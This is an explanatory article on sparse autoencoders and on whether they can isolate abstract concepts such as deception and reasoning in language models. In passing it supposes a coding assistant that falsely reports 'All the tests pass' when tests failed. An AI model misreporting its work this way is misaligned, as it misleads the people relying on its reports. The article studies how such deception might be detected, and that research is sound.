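# Finding and testing features for abstract concepts with sparse autoencoders

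## Sparse autoencoders and what makes a concept abstract

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a combination of a few units from a very large set. Ideally, each unit stands for one property that a person can recognise, such as a place name, a programming language or a sarcastic tone. SAEs are attractive because researchers don't have to decide in advance which properties to look for. They isolate properties marked by particular words or characters fairly convincingly, but it is much less clear how well they isolate properties like deception or reasoning. This is partly because people use "abstract" to mean several different things, and because a search for an abstract concept can fail in several ways that look the same from outside.

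### Activations and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. An SAE takes one activation at a time as input, as Shu, Wu and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Because the layers mix in information from earlier tokens, the activation at the word "bridge" can contain information about the passage so far as well as about bridges.

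The numbers are hard to interpret one by one because a single neuron (one position in the list) can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which the model stores more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap.

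In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect on purpose in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five synthetic properties of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each property was usually absent, the network represented more of them, at angles that were no longer right angles.

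Representing more properties than there are dimensions causes interference. Suppose five directions, each representing a property, are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A property present at strength 1 then gives a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes these false readings. But if two properties occur together with an absent one between them, the absent property reads 0.62 and the two present ones read only 0.19, so the same correction leaves only the absent property. The method therefore works only if properties rarely occur together, which is what "sparse" means here. Large models have thousands of dimensions and room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference between any two of them can be far smaller. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear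 how much of their result carries over to real networks.

### Encoder, decoder and the price of an active latent

If a model stores properties as overlapping directions and uses only a few at a time, one can try to recover the directions by looking for a set that rebuilds every activation from a few members. An SAE does this in two steps. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, an encoder turns the activation $h$ into a longer list $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

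$$z = f(h), \qquad \hat{h} = b + Dz$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The encoder is usually a linear map followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent has a direction it reads. The direction it writes is its column of the matrix $D$. The columns form the dictionary, and $b$ is a fixed offset. There are normally many more latents than numbers in $h$.

Training adjusts all of this to make a loss small. In the L1 form the loss is

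$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error and the right-hand term adds up the sizes of all the latents' activations and charges a price $\lambda$ for them. A high price silences more latents and loses information; a low one leaves many latents active, and they become harder to interpret. The TopK form drops the penalty. It keeps the $K$ largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, credit the idea to work by Makhzani and Frey in 2014, well before anyone applied it to language models.

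An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. The token "Bridge" in "I've crossed the Golden Gate Bridge more often than you've had hot dinners" has activation $h = (2.0,\ 1.0,\ 0.1)$. The SAE has six latents and $b = 0$. Three latents read and write along the three axes and represent references to the bridge, tourist attractions and boasting, respectively. The other three have negative pre-activations on this token, so the ReLU sets them to zero.

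Under the L1 loss with $\lambda = 0.4$, the best activation for a latent that reconstructs a coordinate of size $a$ is $a - 0.2$, because beyond that point more activation adds more penalty than it removes error. The best code is therefore $z = (1.8,\ 0.8,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$. The latents for the bridge and the tourist attraction stay active, with somewhat reduced values, which is a known side effect of the L1 penalty. The boasting latent is zero even though the model's activation contains a trace of boasting, because switching it on at 0.1 would remove 0.01 of error and add 0.04 of penalty. With TopK and $K = 2$, the two strong latents keep their full values of 2.0 and 1.0, but the boasting latent is still zero because two other latents are larger.

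Training rewards good reconstruction from few latents, and neither loss measures meaning. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the recovery of any particular structure as a separate matter. After training, a person or another language model looks at the text on which a latent is active and proposes what it stands for. A latent with a proposed interpretation is a feature, as in "a Golden Gate Bridge feature", though many papers use "latent" and "feature" interchangeably.

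The current wave of this work goes back to 2023. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activation vectors from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and trained L1 dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents, studying one with 4,096 most closely. A rater who did not know which were latents and which were neurons gave the latents a median score of 12 (above 8 counted as quite interpretable) and the neurons a median of 0, meaning that he could not even form a hypothesis. The rater was one of the paper's authors and scored only 162 latents and neurons, but the gap is wide. Other researchers had independently taken up sparse autoencoders in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Cunningham and colleagues had recently released a manuscript on them. The features that Bricken and colleagues examined in depth respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64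 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). They say they chose these because they are easy to check.

### Three meanings of "abstract"

None of those four is abstract in any ordinary sense. "Abstract" has at least three senses in the literature on concepts and on language models, and a concept can be abstract in one sense but not in another.

A concept can be called abstract because it lacks a physical referent, as justice does, or because it sits high in a hierarchy, as animal sits above dog and dog above beagle. Psychologists call these dimensions concreteness and specificity. Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020), in *On abstraction*, compared them for more than 13,000 English nouns. They measured concreteness by people's ratings and specificity by a noun's position in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to particular. The two correlated only moderately. "Furniture",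 for example, is a general term, but every piece of furniture is a solid object. Concepts without a physical referent can also be more or less specific. Bolognesi (2025), in *Beyond concreteness*, gives restorative justice as a narrower kind of justice. Some of the confusion between the two senses comes from differences between fields. According to *Specificity ratings for Italian data*, cognitive scientists tend to use "abstraction" to mean distance from perception, and computer scientists tend to use it to mean the inclusiveness of a category.

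Research on language models also uses "abstract" to describe states or processes of the model itself, such as reasoning, hesitating or deceiving. Papers switch between senses of the word without saying so. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) opens by reporting highly abstract features in a large commercial model, and its examples range from famous people and cities to lying and power-seeking. A city is a physical and very specific thing, so "abstract" in that case seems to mean mostly that the latent responds to the city in several languages and in pictures.

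Each sense of "abstract" creates a different problem for an SAE. Many words refer to animals, and a latent may respond to "dog" and "beagle" but not to "heifer". Texts about justice often use the vocabulary of courts and fairness, so a latent for that vocabulary is easy to mistake for a latent for the idea of justice. A model can deceive someone without using any characteristic vocabulary. In all three cases, no fixed set of words is enough to tell whether the concept is present.

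### Mentioned and enacted

When a concept describes a state or process of the model, we must also distinguish mentioning the concept from enacting it. A newspaper report of a fraud trial mentions deception, whereas a model enacts it by deceiving its user. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn about their own findings that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

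Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, lists one that most strongly promotes the words "lies", "falsehood" and "lie" in the model's output, with "truthful" and "truth" a little further down. This list is evidence about vocabulary, and the presence of "truth" on it suggests a topic, the truth or falsity of statements, more than the act of deceiving. The label "deception feature", though natural, could therefore be misleading.

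Enactment is also hard to define. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity in order to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes honest mistakes, hallucinations and reflexes. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice is probably executing a learned response rather than trying to change what Alice believes. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player expects the opponent to conclude. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the model would have done if the other party had believed something else, which a single transcript does not show. Smith and colleagues also think it is unclear whether a model that lies when prompted to play a con artist is deceiving anyone or following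 an instruction to write fiction.

An analyst can fairly test a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge by typing the bridge's name, because the feature should respond to text that refers to the bridge, and the name does. Templeton and colleagues found that their bridge feature's strongest activations were nearly all on such references, with weaker activations on similar bridges and other tourist sights.

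Typing "deception" only produces text that mentions deception. If the latent fires, the analyst learns that it responds to the word. If it doesn't fire, it could still be an excellent detector of the model's own deception, because the model hasn't deceived anyone. When the model does deceive, its words may not reveal it. A coding assistant that writes "All the tests pass" is being honest if they do, but may be lying if two failed and the failure log is in its context. The sentence is the same in both cases, so whether it is deceptive depends on how it relates to what the model has computed about the tests and on why the model wrote it.

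The same gap appears in larger checks. Bricken and colleagues could score every token for Arabic script by its characters. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature was active. They expected trouble even with "text concerning fantasy games", and Templeton and colleagues state that the technique does not extend to more abstract features.

### Four failures that look alike

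Suppose an analyst tests a candidate deception feature on a passage in which the model deceives someone, and finds that the latent's activation is zero. Quite different problems could explain this result.

The model may have no general representation of deception. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks. An opponent can learn to expect them, yet the program may contain nothing that corresponds to "discovered attack", because it finds each move separately by searching through possible continuations. They don't find that exact mechanism very plausible for language models, but they do expect the simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception to run on separate special-purpose mechanisms. If so, no dictionary, however large, will yield one latent for all these kinds of deception.

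Alternatively, the model represents deception but no latent captures it, as happened with boasting in the invented example. SAEs do lose some information. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction from their 4,096 latents, they kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting the next token. Lamsiyah and colleagues list several possible reasons why a search finds nothing: the choice of layer or component, the constraints on the dictionary, its training data and the encoder's errors. An analyst can test for missed information by training a probe, a simple classifier, on $h$ with labelled examples. If the probe succeeds on new cases where every latent fails, the information was probably in the activation.

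The right latent may also exist but fail to fire on some valid cases. Even the Arabic script feature failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-specific latent was active in exactly those places. Broad concepts are especially prone to such gaps because narrower latents can split up their cases or fire in place of the broad latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from an inactive latent that the information is absent. It makes sense to look for other latents that fire on the missed cases, and retraining the SAE may not help.

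In the remaining failure, which is easy to mistake for success, the latent fires on the deceptive passage but also on much other text. A supposed deception feature might also fire on crime novels, reports of fraud trials, or any passage in which somebody turns out to be wrong. Only 25% of the tokens that triggered the Arabic feature at its weakest activations were Arabic, compared with 98% at activations above 5, so someone who inspected only the strongest examples would have overestimated how specific the feature was to Arabic.

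An analyst can sort the misses from the false alarms for Arabic script by counting characters, but analysts may disagree about the right answer for a test passage of enacted deception. If the model was only playing a part, a deception latent that stayed at zero throughout the model's lies may have been working correctly.

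## Concepts spread over many directions

In the invented Golden Gate example, the boasting latent stayed at zero because the activation contained only a trace of boasting. A strongly present concept can also fail to activate any latent if the model spreads it thinly over many directions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyze this case mathematically in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using reasoning as their example. Other researchers have studied concepts that occupy only a few dimensions but have a shape that no single direction can capture.

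### A stable cue and a varying remainder

Text in which a model reasons step by step tends to contain certain words, such as "wait". Otherwise it varies a lot, because a writer can phrase the same argument, and divide it into steps, in many ways. Ma and colleagues model an activation on such text as the sum of a part that stays the same and a part that varies:

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

Here $v_1$ is a fixed direction, the cue, and $a$ is its strength. The random vector $g$ follows a Gaussian distribution spread evenly over $k-1$ further directions, $v_2$ to $v_k$, all at right angles to the cue and to each other. Each coordinate of $g$ has variance $1/(k-1)$, so the expected squared length of $g$ (its energy) is 1 however many directions there are. If $a = b$, the cue and the varying part have the same average energy, but the cue's energy is all in one coordinate.

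Ma and colleagues then give the SAE the best possible dictionary, with columns exactly $v_1$ to $v_k$. Without a sparsity penalty, it would reconstruct $h$ perfectly, so any error comes from the penalty. Because the directions are perpendicular, the L1 loss splits into a separate problem for each coordinate $x$ of $h$, minimising $(x - z)^2 + \lambda|z|$. For positive $z$, the slope is $2(z - x) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = x - \lambda/2$. The solution therefore moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if its absolute value is less than $\lambda/2$. This rule, called soft thresholding, turned 2.0 into 1.8 in the Golden Gate example.

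Theorem 3.1 of the paper gives an upper limit on how much of the varying part survives. With $u = \lambda\sqrt{k-1}/(2b)$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|z_{2:k}\|_2^2\right] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

The left side is the average energy in the latents for $v_2$ to $v_k$. The quantity $u$ is the threshold $\lambda/2$ divided by the typical size of one coordinate, $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. As the number of directions grows, each coordinate shrinks while the threshold stays fixed, so the energy in these latents falls exponentially.

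With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.25. The cue drops from 1 to 0.75, keeping 56% of its energy. How much of the varying part remains depends on how many directions it occupies. The paper's appendix gives the exact expression behind the bound, and the last column below shows its values.

| Directions ($k-1$) | Typical size of a coordinate | Chance that it passes 0.25 | Bound on recovered energy | Exact recovered energy |
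|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 32% | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 4.6% | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 256 | 0.0625 | 0.006% | 0.00007 | 0.000006 |

With 16 directions, about five of the latents for the varying part are active on a typical input. With 256 directions, all of these latents are zero on about 98% of inputs, even though the varying part is on average as strong as the cue.

This affects any search for a reasoning feature that uses contrastive selection, which picks the latents whose activation differs most between reasoning text and other text. The cue latent will rank first because few other candidates remain, and it may separate the two kinds of text very well. The mechanism differs from feature absorption, in which latents for nested concepts compete.

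The appendix has a similar result for TopK SAEs. A cue of size 1 is nearly always among the $K$ latents kept. With 16 other directions the chance of losing it is at most about 1%, even if $K = 1$. The share of the varying part's energy that survives is on average no more than

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\bigl(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\bigr)$$

For $K = 4$ and 256 directions this comes to 0.23, so the guaranteed loss is much smaller than under the L1 penalty. The bound is weak at realistic settings. The open model Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation at a given layer, and researchers have trained SAEs on it with $K$ between 64 and 256. With $K = 64$, the bound would allow 31% of the varying part's energy to survive even if that part filled every dimension except the cue's. The true share would probably be lower, since the other contents of the activation take up some of the same 64 places.

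### Does reasoning have a direction of its own?

Whether the theorem applies to reasoning depends on what belongs in $v_1$ and what belongs in $g$. Because $g$ averages to zero, anything that all reasoning activations share is part of $v_1$, and nothing in the derivation requires $v_1$ to be a word. If the language model had a direction that was active whenever it reasoned, whatever the wording, an SAE would keep that direction as easily as it keeps "wait". Adding it to the example as a second stable term of size 1 gives a second latent at 0.75. So the theorem describes what happens to a behaviour that has no shared direction, but it can't establish that reasoning is such a behaviour. Ma and colleagues offer the theoretical model only as motivation for their experiments.

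There is some evidence that parts of reasoning do have their own directions. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction for each of several behaviours, including backtracking (giving up a line of argument and trying another), estimating uncertainty and testing examples. They used two small models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and tested each direction on 50 new tasks. Adding a direction to the model's activations produced more of the corresponding behaviour, and subtracting it produced less. Most of the behaviours had distinct directions.

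Such a direction may simply make the model write "Wait", after which backtracking is the natural way to continue. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tests the simplest version of this explanation. It projects its backtracking directions onto the directions that the model uses to score candidate next tokens, counting only tokens related to backtracking. It concludes that a boost to those tokens could not explain the behaviour. This rules out a direct boost, but later layers could still use the added direction to make those tokens more likely.

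The assumption that there is no shared direction therefore looks doubtful for backtracking. It may still hold for reasoning as a whole, since it isn't obvious what a geometry proof and a medical diagnosis would have in common inside a model.

The perfect dictionary is also an idealisation, though Ma and colleagues chose it to favour the SAE. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) point out in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that a real dictionary has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. In their analysis, an SAE with a suitably restricted encoder is pushed towards right angles only among latents that are active together.

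The extra latents in a large dictionary could help if, for example, reasoning about equations usually moved the same twenty coordinates in the same proportions. One latent could then represent the whole pattern, and the penalty would apply once instead of twenty times. The Gaussian model rules this out by making every combination of $v_2$ to $v_k$ equally likely. But the model overestimates recovery by letting latents go negative. A ReLU SAE with the same directions would recover only half as much of the varying part.

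### Each encoder suits some shapes of concept

Ma and colleagues hold the dictionary fixed and ask what the penalty removes. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) look at the encoder instead and argue that each SAE design can isolate only concepts with a certain geometry. They reason that a latent can stand for one concept only if its receptive field, the region of activation space in which it is active, matches the region that the concept occupies.

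In a ReLU SAE, each latent's receptive field (the set of inputs that activate it) is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant whose latents stay at zero until they pass a learned threshold. Latents of either kind can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from all the others. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents for each input, which gives its latents wedge-shaped receptive fields that suit concepts lying at different angles. Because that number is the same for every input, TopK works best if all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

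Hindupur and colleagues tested the first of these limits on artificial clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing a concept. A straight line could separate some clusters from the rest, but not others. They scored latents by F1, which combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the cluster's points on which it fires, and has a maximum of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a cluster that a line could separate but never exceeded 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK latents scored rather poorly on both.

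For the second limit, they made five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with similar total variance spread evenly over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. This is close to the varying part in Ma and colleagues' model, except that here the researchers trained the SAEs. Much as one would expect from the theorem, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $K$ exceeded the cluster's dimension.

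The ReLU result suggests that sparsity does not always suppress a concept that is spread out. ReLU SAEs used more latents on the wider clusters, and they kept the error below 20% for nearly all of the clusters across the settings that Hindupur and colleagues tried. This is consistent with the theorem, because the exponential loss sets in only when the penalty is large compared with the individual coordinates. With $\lambda = 0.05$ in the worked example, the threshold would be 0.025 and most of the 256 coordinates would pass it. The SAE would then keep the concept but split it among well over a hundred active latents, so an analyst would find no single latent that stands for it.

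Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE, SpaDE, to avoid both limits. Its latents respond to how close an activation is to learned reference points, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test. It also did best on parts of speech in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, and on ten classes of photographs, with perfect scores for classes including French horns and petrol pumps.

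None of these concepts is abstract in the way that deception or reasoning is, and they are mutually exclusive by design, since a word in the artificial grammar is either a noun or a verb. Abstract concepts can occur together, as in a deceptive sentence that is also polite and about money. Later work suggests that this is an obstacle for SpaDE. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SpaDE on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, where it explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with 84% or more for the standard designs. They also show that when concepts occur together, each reference point represents a particular combination of them, so the method can't separate the individual concepts.

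### Concepts that form a curve

Some concepts need more than one number to represent them. The days of the week form a cycle, but a single direction can only arrange them in a line, which puts Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work that found language models place the days on a circle in a plane. Researchers call this a multidimensional feature, and also a feature manifold if its values lie along a curve or surface.

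An SAE can in principle represent the circle with a few latents whose directions span the plane, but it can also use many latents, each active only on a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, so a single circle could take up dozens of them. When the arcs are shorter, fewer latents are active at once, and the training objective rewards that even if it makes nothing easier to interpret.

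Each latent used to cover the circle is one fewer for other concepts. Michaud and colleagues model this trade-off by assuming that the loss on a manifold falls in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents cover it, and that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size, but if $\beta$ is smaller, latents accumulate on the common manifolds. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, and all the others needed one latent each. With $\beta$ well below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents covered the manifold.

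That simulation shows what could happen, but Michaud and colleagues say they don't know whether it happens in real SAEs. However, when they trained SAEs on points that varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, extra latents stopped helping early on. If the manifolds in language models are like that, they may cause little trouble.

Bhalla and colleagues examined the question in a real model. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold, and the same group is active at every point. In shattering, each latent is active only on its own patch. In dilution, many latents with overlapping patches are active at each point, so the group is much larger than necessary and its latents have no clearly separate roles.

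The first experiment used TopK SAEs with 512 latents, trained on artificial data from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, with four present in each example. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when $K$ was about 4. Capture got worse with smaller $K$, and larger $K$ led to dilution. An analyst who wants a compact representation therefore has to match $K$ to the data, but nobody knows the right value in advance for a real model.

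Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents each, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled activations for nine concepts: colour, temperature, age, geographical location, day, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. Most of these are simple quantities that a prompt can state outright, as in "They are 40 years old." Only formality and political bias are close to abstract. Bhalla and colleagues also checked that moving an activation along a curve changes the model's output smoothly, but the tasks they list for this cover only temperature, age, year, colour and day.

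On average across the concepts, reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents far exceeded the number of dimensions in the manifold, which places these SAEs in dilution. For example, some of the latents for years are active on years with a particular last digit, while others carry information about the decade. Someone who looked only at a latent of the first kind would reasonably call it a digit feature and might never suspect that it helps to represent time. Individual latents also differed between SAEs, but the curves they jointly traced were very similar.

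The same thing could happen with dishonesty if a model represents it as a range from tactful omission to outright fraud. A latent for one part of the range would miss most cases of dishonesty, and an analyst who tested it alone would count those misses as failures of the latent. This is speculation, because Bhalla and colleagues did not test such a case.

If latents work in groups, researchers need a way to find them. Comparing the directions that latents write does not work well, since latents for neighbouring patches of a curve may point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with an Ising model, a statistical model from physics. For each pair of latents, it estimates whether activity in one makes activity in the other more or less likely, given the activity of all the others. A strong link, positive or negative, suggests that two latents belong to the same manifold.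 Negative links count because latents for separate patches of a manifold exclude each other. Applied to an SAE for Llama without any labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. Bhalla and colleagues nonetheless call it a workaround, since dilution blurs the links it relies on.

With this method, Bhalla and colleagues also found a group of latents they had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This is the best sign in these studies that latents can jointly represent an abstract concept, since uncertainty has no physical referent and comes in degrees. But that text mentions uncertainty, and Bhalla and colleagues did not test whether the same latents respond when the model is unsure of its own answer.

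## Training on single tokens or on longer passages

A standard SAE learns from one token's activation at a time. Its training loss is a sum over tokens, so shuffling the activations across documents would not change it. But a topic, an intention or a line of argument usually extends over dozens or hundreds of tokens. Since 2025 several groups have therefore trained SAEs that link the latents of neighbouring tokens or that learn from activations averaged over a passage. These SAEs seem to be better at representing what a passage is about, but it is less clear that they are better at representing concepts like deception or reasoning.

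### Why single tokens favour words and punctuation

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) explain in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that much of a token's activation has to encode the token's place in the text and what comes next, which change from token to token. The activation also contains information about the topic, but an SAE limited to about twenty latents per token will use many of them for the information that keeps changing. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) list dozens of latents in a single public SAE that respond to the word "the".

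Training for sparsity can also make an SAE less likely to learn a separate latent for a topic. In a passage about photosynthesis, an SAE could represent the word "plants" with one latent for the word and another for plant biology, or with a single latent for "plants" in biology texts. The second option activates one latent instead of two, so an SAE with a large enough dictionary would tend to learn it. The topic is then split across many word-specific latents, even if the model represents it the same way at every token.

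According to Der and colleagues, Lubana and colleagues made a related criticism in 2025, that standard SAEs treat token positions as independent. Lubana's group proposes splitting each activation into a part that is predictable from the earlier text and a part that the current token adds. The topic of a passage would presumably fall mostly into the predictable part.

### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues still use single tokens as input but reward consistency between neighbouring tokens. They assume the meaning of a text changes slowly while its grammar changes with every word. In "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", a latent for plant biology should be active throughout, whereas a latent for plural nouns should be active only on "plants".

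Their design, the Temporal SAE, reserves the first 20% of its latents for high-level properties and the rest for low-level ones. The high-level latents must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and all the latents together must reconstruct it too, so the low-level latents learn whatever the high-level ones miss. If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $\hat{h}_t^{\text{high}}$ its reconstruction from the high-level latents and $\hat{h}_t$ the full reconstruction, the loss is

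$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \left( \|h_t - \hat{h}_t^{\text{high}}\|_2^2 + \|h_t - \hat{h}_t\|_2^2 \right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$$

where the sum runs over the training batch. The last term, the contrastive loss, applies only to the high-level latents. Each batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, drawn from many different texts. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level latents at the later token of pair $i$ and those at the earlier token of pair $j$. Then

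$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The loss is small when each token resembles its neighbour more than it resembles tokens from other passages. With two pairs, a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between them, the loss is 0.74. If the high-level latents had the same values on all text, they would be perfectly consistent, but the loss would be 1.39. A low loss therefore requires latents that stay the same within a passage and differ between passages.

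Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs with about 16,000 latents on two small open models, Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B. They compared these SAEs with an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, which nests a small dictionary inside a larger one. They trained probes on the latents to predict three properties of tokens in multiple-choice exam questions: the question's subject (their stand-in for meaning), which question the token came from (context) and the token's part of speech.

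Temporal SAEs did clearly better than the other SAEs on meaning and context in both models and lost little or nothing on part of speech. The same pattern appeared on Wikipedia articles and other web pages. The temporal SAEs' reconstructions explained 94% of the variance in Pythia and 75% in Gemma, at most one point less than those of the other SAEs. The separation was incomplete, however, since probes found information about parts of speech in both the high-level and low-level latents.

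These tests provide little evidence about abstract concepts, because the subject of a question, such as European history or medicine, is a topic rather than an abstract concept. The context test is also very close to the training objective, because the contrastive loss rewards latents that are stable within a question and differ between questions. In one variation on Pythia, the researchers compared each token with a randomly chosen earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour. Accuracy on context rose by 11 percentage points, but accuracy on meaning fell by 2 points and on part of speech by 10. Consistency over a longer range therefore made the latents better at recognising a particular passage, but no better at recognising its subject.

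The smoothness assumption may also be wrong for some concepts. Der and colleagues observe that conceptual latents in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered tokens. If a model represents deception only at the points where it commits to a false claim, the contrastive loss does not train the SAE to represent deception in its high-level latents.

A Temporal SAE does not keep surface cues out of a search by contrastive selection either. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues applied one to 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses in which human raters had marked the response they preferred. They ranked latents by how much more active they were on the rejected responses. The top fifteen included "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions", but "the word the" and "phone numbers" ranked above the second of these. The researchers attributed several of the less relevant latents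 to length, since rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. The Matryoshka SAE did worse on the same data, returning features such as bicycle components.

Other researchers have started to use the method. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracks the latents of a Temporal SAE as a model learns to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning. It reports that problems of medium difficulty strengthen features for both computation and multi-step reasoning. This is a new application of the method and does not repeat the original tests.

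### Averaging over a turn of conversation

Der and colleagues average the model's activations over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and train an otherwise standard SAE to reconstruct the average. They compare the averaging to a low-pass filter, which removes fast variation and keeps slow variation.

To see how strong the effect can be, suppose each activation is the sum of a topic part of length 1, the same at every token, and a word part of length 2 that is unrelated from one token to the next. The topic then accounts for 20% of the energy (squared length) at a single token. Averaging over 128 tokens leaves the topic part unchanged and divides the energy of the word part by 128, from 4 to 0.03, so the topic accounts for 97%. In real text, the word parts are related across tokens. A passage about a trial repeats "court" and "judge", so the average keeps a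 trace of that vocabulary. Averaging therefore removes words that occur once much better than words typical of the topic.

The researchers trained their SAE, which has 32,768 latents with about 128 active per turn, on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the assistant wrote that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95 (the correct answer is 88). The active latents included some automatically labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". In the same example, an ordinary SAE trained on the same conversations activated only latents for digits and numerical reasoning.

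If these labels are right, averaging has revealed a property that can't be identified by a fixed set of words. But chatbots may get digit puzzles wrong so often that a latent for any answer to one, right or wrong, would receive the same label. Running the SAE on a correct answer to the same puzzle would help distinguish these possibilities. Der and colleagues also chose this example by hand because it showed a clear contrast.

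For a larger comparison, the researchers used 2,000 turns and two tests, with a language model as judge. In the first test, the judge saw a structured summary of a turn and two lists of latent descriptions from different SAEs, and chose the list that described the turn more fully. The turn-averaged SAE won 87.9% of these comparisons. In the second, the judge had to pick the right turn from ten candidates using only the descriptions. The turn-averaged SAE scored 73.9%, while an ordinary SAE scored 95.0% when the researchers ranked its latents by their highest activation on any token. The averaged latents described the kind of text more fully but lost many of the details that distinguish one turn from another.

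### Chunk-level SAEs

Averaging changes how much text an SAE receives, but the SAE still has to reconstruct whatever vocabulary and formatting survive in the average. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the target as well as the input. They took neighbouring chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, A and B, from the same document and ran the model on each separately so that neither chunk's activations contained information from the other. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the chunks' average activations, and let $\hat{y}(\mu_A)$ be the SAE's output for input $\mu_A$.

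The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs its own input, much like a turn-averaged SAE:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mean}} = \|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|_2^2$$

The Cross-Chunk version predicts the neighbour, in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|_2^2 + \|\hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|_2^2\right)$$

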